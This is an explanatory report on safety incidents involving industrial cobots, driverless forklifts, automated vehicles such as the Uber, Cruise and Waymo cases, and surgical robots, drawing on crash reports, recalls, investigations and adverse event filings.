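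The Mainz tests covered only slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure, because tissue tolerates short loads better.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes these contact rules without changing the method. The rules now appear in Part 2, which is for companies that build robots into a workplace, while Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. The new edition also drops the idea of a collaborative robot, so designers must verify the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding equipment. Zanella and colleagues explain this change as a response to the belief that collaborative robots are safe by design, which can lead companies to take too few precautions.

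Another change relevant to the recorded accidents is that Part 1 now expressly includes risks from misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An example would be someone reaching towards a moving robot to free a stuck part. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, since somebody who gains access to a networked robot could change its safety settings.

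### How hard does a cobot hit?

The contact rules treat a collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the soft tissue the impact compresses. The robot's "effective mass" is the weight the person would feel at the point of contact. It depends on the arm's position and direction of movement as well as the robot's weight.

Zanella and colleagues use an example in which the robot has an effective mass of 3 kilograms and moves at 1 metre per second towards a body part of 1 kilogram. The energy of the robot's motion is:

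½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 joules

This is about the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 15 centimetres. If the body part is free to move, much of that energy doesn't go into the tissue. The robot pushes the body part along until both move at the same speed, which is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 metres per second because momentum is conserved. Together they still have ½ × 4 × 0.75² = 1.125 joules of kinetic energy. The tissue absorbs the remaining 0.375 joules, a quarter of the original energy.

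The general formula for the energy that goes into the tissue is:

½ × Mm ÷ (M + m) × v²

where M is the effective mass of the robot, m is the mass of the body part and v is the speed of impact. The formula assumes that nothing else absorbs energy and that the robot's motors do not push during the impact.

Now suppose the hand is resting against a steel table and cannot move away. The robot has to stop completely, so all 1.5 joules go into the tissue. The table below gives the same calculation for other speeds, starting with the 250 millimetres per second allowed in manual mode.

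| Robot speed | Energy absorbed if the body part can move | Energy absorbed if it is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.02 J | 0.09 J |
| 1 m/s | 0.375 J | 1.5 J |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 J | 6 J |

Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, which doubles the force in the spring model. Trapping the hand has the same effect. It also makes the limit stricter if the contact lasts longer than half a second, because the higher allowance applies only to brief impacts. A movement that is acceptable in open space may therefore be unacceptable next to a table, where it could trap a hand, even with the same robot, program and speed.

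The calculation also understates what can happen to a trapped hand. A real robot's motors keep pushing after the impact unless the robot detects the contact and stops, as happened with the die-casting robot in 1984, which kept pushing. Pinching is among the most common mechanisms in the severe injury data, so the space around the arm may matter as much as its speed. EU-OSHA advises leaving enough clearance to prevent the robot from crushing someone against a building or another machine. It also recommends that the robot stop on contact and, where possible, reverse to free the person.

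### Sharp tools and workpieces

A force limit does little to prevent cuts, because a thin edge concentrates even a small force on a tiny area. The standard therefore limits pressure separately. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, says the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while the force limits usually matter for broad contact with the arm or its padding.

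However, the pressure limits come from studies of blunt contact and pain and were not designed to predict when an edge breaks the skin. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues tried to find that point by experiment in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026). They mounted pigs' feet on one pendulum as a substitute for human hands and struck them with another representing the robot. The striking parts were an aluminium wedge, an unfinished aluminium edge and a sheet 1.6 millimetres thick. They ran 1,080 tests with glancing blows at 1 to 2 metres per second, and the feet could swing away.

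Most impacts left no more than a mark. Impacts at an angle of 45 degrees caused cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries in 11% of tests, compared with 19% at 70 degrees, which is closer to a direct hit. With the heavier of two simulated arms, the lowest energies that broke or scraped the skin were about 0.78 joules for the edge, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge.

These figures are the total energy of the moving pendulum, so the comparable number in the earlier example is 1.5 joules. A robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, moving at 1 metre per second, would exceed the energy at which the edge and the sheet caused injuries. Kirschner and colleagues compared these results with earlier tests and found that glancing blows needed more than twice as much energy as perpendicular ones to cause an injury.

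The figure for the edge may be too high, because it is close to the lowest energy tested and some cuts happened even at the gentlest settings. The results also apply only to similar shapes and to hands and fingers. Pig skin differs from human skin, though the researchers think human skin is unlikely to be tougher. Despite these limits, the experiment shows why a company cannot judge safety from the arm alone, because a padded cobot could comply with the force limits when empty and still cut someone with the metal sheet it is carrying.

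EU-OSHA also lists hazards that limits on contact would not remove. A gripper can fail and throw a part, a leaking hose can make the floor slippery, and a worker who has to keep up with the robot can develop strain injuries. Ohio's many claims for falls and overexertion suggest that these less dramatic hazards deserve attention.

### Mobile robots

Mobile robots caused 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found but account for only 6% of the Ohio claims. Part of the difference may be because the Ohio data go back to 2001, when fewer workplaces used mobile robots, while the severe injury data begin in 2015. Ohio's state insurer also doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include many operators of large automated warehouses. Transport, warehousing and utilities together produced four of the 1,076 claims. Mobile robots may also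 cause a larger share of severe injuries than of minor ones, but the two datasets are too different to test this.

The contact limits for robot arms were not written for driverless vehicles. Part 1 of the 2025 standard excludes applications on mobile platforms, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The United States has a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. A loaded forklift is heavy enough to crush someone even at low speed, so driverless vehicles mainly rely on detecting people and stopping before contact.

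The laser-guided forklift death that Layne describes shows how that can fail. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the death, which happened in December 2015 at a water bottling company in Washington State. The forklifts navigated the warehouse using lasers and reflectors. If a sensor detected an object or person in a forklift's path, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped, then started again by itself once the obstruction was gone. The manufacturer therefore told workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything.

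A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard one of the alarms. Investigators believe a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks, and that he tried to remove it without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered. When the plastic came away, the vehicle resumed operating and lowered the forks, crushing him against its body, and he died in hospital.

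The same restart sequence has killed workers around stationary robots, but this vehicle was not enclosed in a cell. The worker therefore did not have to open a gate or cross a light curtain, either of which might have stopped the vehicle whether or not the plastic was still there. The sensor correctly detected that the obstruction was gone, but it was a mistake to treat a clear sensor as proof that nobody was near the forks.

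The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their written procedures, train workers in the hazards and check that they follow the rules every time. These measures all depend on a worker remembering to press the emergency stop before a job that takes a few seconds. Claims Journal reports that the vehicle already had a sticker warning people to stay clear of the forks. After the death, the company bought long-handled cutting tools so workers could remove plastic without getting under the forks. This is a better safeguard because workers stay out of danger even if they forget the emergency stop. A vehicle that waited for someone to restart it from a safe position after every such stop would offer more protection, but it would also interrupt work more often.

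The same state programme investigated two injuries involving demolition robots, which are mobile machines that an operator drives by remote control. In the first, the operator was moving the power cable when the controller on his waist bumped the machine. The machine moved and pinned him against a wall with one of its outriggers, the legs that keep it steady. He lost consciousness and missed several months of work. In the second, the operator was standing in a tight space between the machine and the wall of an excavation. As he pressed the tool harder into the concrete, an outrigger lifted off the ground, then came down on his foot, breaking bones and damaging nerves. He had 23 years' experience in construction but had used the robot for only five days.

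## What do automated-vehicle crash reports and investigations show?

Most automated-vehicle crash reports describe another driver hitting a slow or stationary automated vehicle. The reports contain much less information about why automated vehicles make mistakes. In the best-documented cases, investigators had to determine the reasons from video, system logs and company files.

### The crash totals

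*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes that companies reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) from July 2021 to June 2025, all involving vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of the crashes.

| Type of crash (light vehicles) | Share of crashes | How often the other vehicle did the striking |
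|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | 97% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% | 94% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | 95% of the backing crashes |
| ADS vehicle alone, hitting something ahead | 10% | Not applicable |
| Sideswipe, opposite direction | 6% | Not stated |
| All other types | 12% | Not stated |

In the first three rows alone, another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle about 910 times, or in 63% of all the light-vehicle crashes. When no safety driver was on board, the ADS vehicle was stationary at the moment of impact in 63% of crashes.

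Annual crash numbers rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with 434 more in the first half of 2025. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, links the rise in driverless crashes to the increasing mileage of these vehicles, so the rise does not show that the technology got worse. Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the crashes in 2021 and 89% in 2025.

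In rear-end and same-direction sideswipe crashes, the test vehicle struck the other vehicle in 14 of the 45 cases where a safety driver took over just before impact, compared with 14 of the 504 where the car was driverless. Safety drivers tend to take over when the car is already heading for something, so their cases include many of the system's own mistakes. The difference therefore does not mean that safety drivers make things worse. The SGO includes these cases only because it covers the 30 seconds before a crash and not just the moment of impact.

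Wiacek does not break the crashes down by company or injury. An older NHTSA summary covers 130 ADS crashes up to 15 May 2022. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 62 of them. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130, and one crash caused a serious injury.

Crashes with no other vehicle involved are more useful for finding faults in the automation, since nobody else's driving can explain them. In 127 of these, the automated driving system was still driving when the vehicle hit something ahead. Nineteen of the 127 involved a pedestrian or an animal. According to Espeland, driverless cars hit fallen debris in 17% of their cases, chains, cables or ropes in 12%, and automatic gate arms in 10%. In one report, debris stuck in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. A hanging chain is hard for a machine to detect because it is thin and surrounded mostly by empty space.

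Some crashes happen while passengers are getting in or out. About a quarter of the driverless cars sideswiped by another vehicle were picking up or dropping off a rider. In two reports that Espeland quotes, the driving software had already stopped the car when a rider opened a rear door on the traffic side and a passing vehicle hit the door. A taxi driver might have told the rider to wait, so a driverless taxi needs another way to warn riders.

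*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) combined federal and Californian reports to compare automated vehicles' crashes with human drivers' crashes in similar conditions. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn and dusk and about twice the odds in turns. Because the study compared sets of recorded crashes rather than crashes per mile, its results are better for suggesting which situations to investigate than for ranking drivers.

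### Driver assistance

The records include many more serious crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise, mainly because many more people use it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026. Of these, 536 happened on highways and 414 on other roads. The percentage increases in the post imply about 350 such crashes in the same months of 2025.

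This number can't be fairly compared with another carmaker's. NHTSA explains that some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others may learn about the crash only if the owner contacts them. A company that collects more data can therefore appear to have more crashes. NHTSA's summary of the order's first ten months listed 392 Level 2 crashes, including 273 for Tesla and 90 for Honda, but those counts partly reflect how well each company could learn about crashes.

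### Does an automated vehicle's braking cause rear-end crashes?

California's records show the same pattern as the federal ones. The state requires companies to report any test-vehicle collision that causes injury or property damage. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that rear-end crashes were the most common type in the early reports. *Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (Petrović, Mijailović and Pešić, 2020) found that rear-end crashes made up a larger share of crashes involving automated vehicles than of those involving conventional ones.

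One explanation is that automated vehicles brake sharply or unexpectedly, and the driver behind cannot stop in time. Another is that they avoid other kinds of crashes, which raises the share in which they are hit from behind. Suppose a human driver has ten crashes and is hit from behind in three of them. If an automated vehicle avoids five of the other seven, it is still hit from behind three times, but out of five crashes, so the share doubles from 30% to 60%.

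Hard braking can make a rear-end crash more likely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking as hard as possible, at 7 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of about 6 metres. If the car in front brakes just as hard as the driver behind, the gap has to be about 20 metres. Someone following one second behind has only 13 metres, which is enough for the gentle stop but not for the hard one. Police would probably blame the driver behind for the crash, but a gentler stop would have prevented it.

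In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after other vehicles hit its cars from behind. Cruise recalled about 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 over unexpected hard braking.

Wiacek's figures suggest that active braking explains only a minority of rear-end crashes across the industry. They cover 411 cases in which another vehicle hit an ADS vehicle from behind while the system was driving.

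| Movement before the impact | No safety driver | Safety driver on board |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% | 68% |
| Moving steadily at a lower speed | 13% | 15% |
| Slowing down | 9% | 17% |

About 50 of the 411 vehicles, or 12%, were slowing down. However, a "stopped" car could have been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds or could have braked to a halt half a second earlier. The two cases have very different implications for the braking dispute.

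The written narratives sometimes help explain a crash. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Atlanta in September 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury. There seems to be little the Waymo could have done differently.

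A crash in Las Vegas two months earlier is less clear. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo was signalling right and slowing for a stop sign when an SUV came up from behind, moved to the right and clipped the Waymo. The SUV then hit a utility pole, and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The narrative does not give the Waymo's braking rate or the distance between the vehicles, so readers cannot tell from it whether the Waymo slowed normally.

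### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first known case of an automated test vehicle killing a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and it carried one safety operator.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the system's logs to reconstruct what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash. The logs did not support the first public impression that nobody could have avoided it. The road was dark, the pedestrian was not on a crosswalk, and the local police chief suggested after watching the video that a human driver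 would have struggled too.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What the system expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Expected her to stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Kept changing its prediction |
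| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found that she would be in its path, too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

The sensors had therefore detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, but the software then misinterpreted the sensor data.

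A driving system predicts an object's path partly from its earlier positions. Uber's software discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle", it lost the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road and started again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it might have failed to predict her path even if it had classified her correctly.

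At 1.2 seconds, the system recognised an emergency, which triggered a second design choice, a one-second delay called action suppression. During the delay, the system held back from emergency braking while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Uber's engineers had added the delay because the company worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something harmless. If the system still could not avoid a collision after that second, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake as hard as it could.

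The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second suppression began. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph, with about a fifth of the energy. This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, which real brakes do not. The same braking could have stopped the car before it reached her if it had started 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the system first expected a bicycle to travel along the next lane.

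The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test system was driving. In simulations that the NTSB cites, Volvo found that this feature would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

That left the human operator as the only backup. An in-car camera showed the operator looking down for most of the final six seconds and up about one second before the impact. Streaming service records showed that a television programme was playing on the operator's phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one some months before the crash. Its managers could watch recordings of the operators but seldom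 did.

No federal reporting order existed in 2018. A basic crash form would have recorded a dark road, a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and an impact at 39 mph. It might also have listed the car as human-driven, because the operator disengaged the system by grabbing the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. Today's 30-second rule prevents that mistake, but investigators could learn about the reclassifications and the one-second delay only from the logs.

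### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a woman and then dragged her. An error by the automated system caused the dragging, which Cruise left out of its first reports.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors and published its findings in *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024), together with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They describe the following sequence:

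1. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction.
2. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the signal. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's lane and drove away.
3. The Cruise car braked and hit her at about 19 mph. It then stopped, with her underneath.
4. The software that identifies the type of collision wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
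5. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over so that it would not block traffic. It moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.
6. The car stopped for good when it detected an apparent problem with a wheel, not because it had recognised that someone was underneath.

Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because an empty car in the middle of a junction endangers others. In this case, pulling over was safe only if the system had classified the collision correctly, and it did not first check whether anyone was under the car. A side camera had part of the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track her correctly after the impact. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known they had hit someone and would have stayed where they were.

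As in the factory restarts, the machine stopped and then moved again without reliable information that a person was in danger.

Cruise had the full video within hours. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. But the company's press statements described only the first impact and the stop. Both its initial crash report to NHTSA and the updated report that the rules then required ten days after the crash omitted the dragging.

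Accounts differ on what regulators saw. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it received the full version ten days later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video in its meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

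California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for its incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

A human driver caused the first impact, and the Cruise car was an unlucky second vehicle. The failure that led to a recall happened in the seconds afterward. Someone who read only the first report would have missed that failure and classed this as a crash that a human driver caused.

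### Stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo's school-bus problem caused no reported collisions, so the SGO did not require any reports about it. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop-sign arm is out, and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo's cars recognised the buses and slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early.

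WXIA-TV in Atlanta found the problem before NHTSA did, broadcasting a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus in September 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, describes the incident on 22 September. The car had no safety operator in the driver's seat. It came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then turned slightly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along its other side. On the way, it passed close to children who were getting off.

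At that point, NHTSA had recorded one media report and no crashes or injuries. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought the same thing had probably happened before.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a company fills in to start a recall. The software was designed both to stay still for a stopped school bus and to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. The second goal had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour.

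Waymo then changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. It released the new version on 20 August 2025, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The new version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved out of the way when it should have stayed still.

This fault would be hard to find by testing each part of the software separately. Predicting other vehicles' movements and making way for buses are both useful, but their combination became dangerous when an improvement to one part changed how often another took control.

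Waymo noticed the first known case through its own monitoring, also on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating an increase in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for the next regular release, and installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count and documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better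 than human drivers. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past.

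The software responded correctly at first and sent the right question to a human agent, but then acted on the agent's incorrect answer. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger vehicles, also passed the bus during that stop, so the law was not easy to enforce against human drivers either. Investigators knew the sequence of events from the bus's cameras and Waymo's record of the exchange with its agent.

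NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide much more than the agency's crash form contains. For each incident, Waymo had to submit at least 30 seconds of video from before and after the violation, the software version, any recordings of remote assistance, and a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If these did not explain the car's decision, Waymo had to provide further data that did. The first fault was in the predictions, which ordinary video would not show.

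In November 2026, almost a year after the recall, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. The original fault may have survived the fix, other faults may produce the same behaviour, or both. The January case shows that other faults caused at least some of the later incidents.

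### One fault across a whole fleet

A gap in a factory's safety fence puts workers at that factory at risk, whereas a fault in a release of driving software is present in every car that runs it. The cars do not all fail at once, because each one fails only in the circumstances that trigger the fault, but a large fleet often encounters even rare circumstances.

Cruise's recall after the San Francisco crash covered 950 vehicles. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. One person driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 770 years to drive 10 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover that distance in five weeks and 100 million miles in about a year. A fault too rare for a test programme to find can therefore still appear several times a year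 on public roads.

Repetition also makes faults easier to recognise if somebody collects the incidents in one place. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives this as a reason for the SGO. For example, NHTSA noticed in incident reports that Waymo vehicles kept hitting chains and gates, and it opened an investigation in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency first cited seven such collisions, and Waymo later told it about nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone, and each might have looked like a minor parking accident on its own.

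The same thing happened to Avride, a smaller company whose test cars had safety monitors in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars moved into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for stationary vehicles and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. The monitors did not prevent these crashes. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles.

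The SGO produced reports in both of those cases because the cars hit something. A driverless car that passes a school bus without touching anyone leaves no crash report, even if the fleet does this repeatedly.

### How a software recall works

A recall is a legal process in which a company tells NHTSA about a safety defect and provides a free remedy. A recall of driving software covers a range of software versions. The remedy is usually a new version that the company sends to the cars over the internet, so a recalled car may not need to go to a garage.

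Robotaxi companies generally own their fleets, so they can install an update without waiting for thousands of private owners to agree. They can also install it before filing a recall.

| Fault | Vehicles | When the company changed the cars | When it filed the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| Waymo cars drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
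| Waymo cars slowed but did not stop for flooded high-speed roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 (temporary restrictions) | 6 May 2026 |
| Avride cars changed lanes or merged too close to others | 223 | By 31 August 2026 (planned) | 20 August 2026 |

In the first two cases, every affected car already had the new software when the recall began. According to the paperwork, Waymo had fixed all 3,067 recalled robotaxis more than three weeks earlier, so the recall did not mean that 3,067 dangerous cars were still on the road. It did put the fault and its supposed remedy on the public record, and it gave NHTSA something specific to check. NHTSA told Waymo that recalls also normally involve eight consecutive quarterly progress reports.

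When a company discovers a fault before it has a software fix, it may restrict where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. The software still had the fault, but the cars were less likely to meet the conditions that triggered it. NHTSA later reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a permanent remedy. Waymo's software could also take cars into closed construction zones on freeways at speed. NHTSA noted that Waymo limited freeway driving while its engineers worked on an update.

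Like a fence around a factory robot, these restrictions protect people by keeping the machine away from situations it cannot handle. They are quick to put in place and easy to understand, but they depend on the company knowing in advance where the danger is. A flood, for example, may reach a road that nobody has marked as at risk.

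## What do adverse event filings on surgical robots show?

Most filings on surgical robots describe broken instruments, electrical faults or systems that stopped working. Some also report injuries or deaths, but few contain enough information to show whether the robot caused them.

### How a teleoperated surgical robot can fail

The best-known teleoperated surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) lists its three main components as a surgeon console, a vision cart and a patient cart. The surgeon sits at the console, watches a magnified three-dimensional image from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controls. Software turns those movements into commands for the patient cart's arms, which hold the camera and small instruments that enter the body through narrow openings. Foot pedals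 switch on an electric current that cuts tissue or seals blood vessels. A colleague beside the patient changes the instruments, and an insufflator pumps carbon dioxide into the body cavity to make room to work.

Each part can fail in its own way. The examples below come from *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2013), which covers recalls and adverse event reports on the da Vinci up to 2012.

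| Part | What it does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Console | Reads the surgeon's hand movements | A part in the hand control could fail and cause uncontrolled movement |
| Software | Turns hand movements into commands | A crash could force the team to restart the system |
| Arms | Hold and move the instruments and camera | A brake could let an arm sink under its own weight when the power was off |
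| Instruments | Grip, cut and sew | Corroded scissor blades could break off |
| Energy delivery | Sends current through an instrument | Current could jump through a hole in the insulating cover |
| Imaging | Shows the surgeon the inside of the body | The picture could blur or disappear |

The first four examples come from recalls, which are better evidence of a defect than most filings because the manufacturer has confirmed the problem. A 2010 recall of 782 systems is especially relevant to surgeons' control over the machine, because the jaws of a gripper or pair of scissors could close without a command and then stay shut when the surgeon tried to open them.

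The da Vinci also monitors itself for faults. For example, each joint has two position sensors, and the system stops in a safe state if their readings differ too much. Restarting clears some faults, but others end the robotic part of the operation. Stopping a surgical robot can leave instruments inside an anaesthetised patient partway through an operation, whereas stopping a factory robot usually protects the people around it.

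### The filings from 2000 to 2013

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the founding study of these filings. Earlier researchers had read between a few hundred and about two thousand reports by hand. This team searched 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's database, for the names of surgical robots and their makers.

Much of the useful information was in free text, so the team wrote software to extract it. The software matched the text against dictionaries of injuries, operations, instruments and malfunctions. It also detected negation, so a phrase such as "no injury occurred" would not count as an injury. The researchers reviewed the output by hand. They found 160 reports in which the filer described an injury but labelled the event a malfunction or "other".

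Removing duplicates left 10,624 reports: 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries, 144 deaths and 1,028 events with another label or none. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so there was roughly one report for every 160 operations.

| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Labelled as injuries | Converted to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 38 |
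| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 330 |
| Lost or poor video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 145 |
| Other, such as broken cables and power supply faults | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 62 |

Some reports appear in more than one row. The study's abstract gives 8.6% for unintended operation, and later articles repeat that figure, but the detailed count of 1,078 corresponds to 10.1%.

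The malfunctions that most often injured patients differed from those that most often interrupted operations. About 17% of the arcing reports involved an injury, typically a burn, but surgeons rarely had to abandon the robot because of arcing. System errors and video problems caused few reported injuries but accounted for 59% of all conversions, in which the surgeon finishes with ordinary keyhole instruments or through a large incision. Overall, 10.4% of the events interrupted the procedure. Teams restarted the system in 3.1% of events, converted in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%; some events involved more than one of these responses.

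The "unintended operation" category includes movements that the surgeon had not commanded, instruments that would not move, and instruments that the system did not recognise. Its total of 1,078 is therefore not a count of uncommanded movements.

The definitions affect the other shares too. In the 2013 report, Alemzadeh and colleagues classed 40% of all filings as broken instruments, a broader category that included breakages in which nothing fell into the patient.

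Reporting habits also changed. The FDA received about 32 times as many reports in 2013 as in 2006, while the number of operations grew tenfold. Intuitive began reporting more instrument problems in 2012, mainly broken cables, and publicity about robotic surgery encouraged more filings in 2013. The rate of reported injuries and deaths, counted by when they happened, stayed fairly steady from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

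### Why did some specialties report more deaths?

Alemzadeh and colleagues compared heart, chest, head and neck surgery with gynaecology, urology and general surgery from 2007 to 2013.

| Reports per 100,000 operations | Heart, chest, head and neck | Gynaecology, urology and general |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 52.2 | 5.7 |
| Injuries | 91.0 | 71.5 |
| Conversions | 89.7 | 29.2 |

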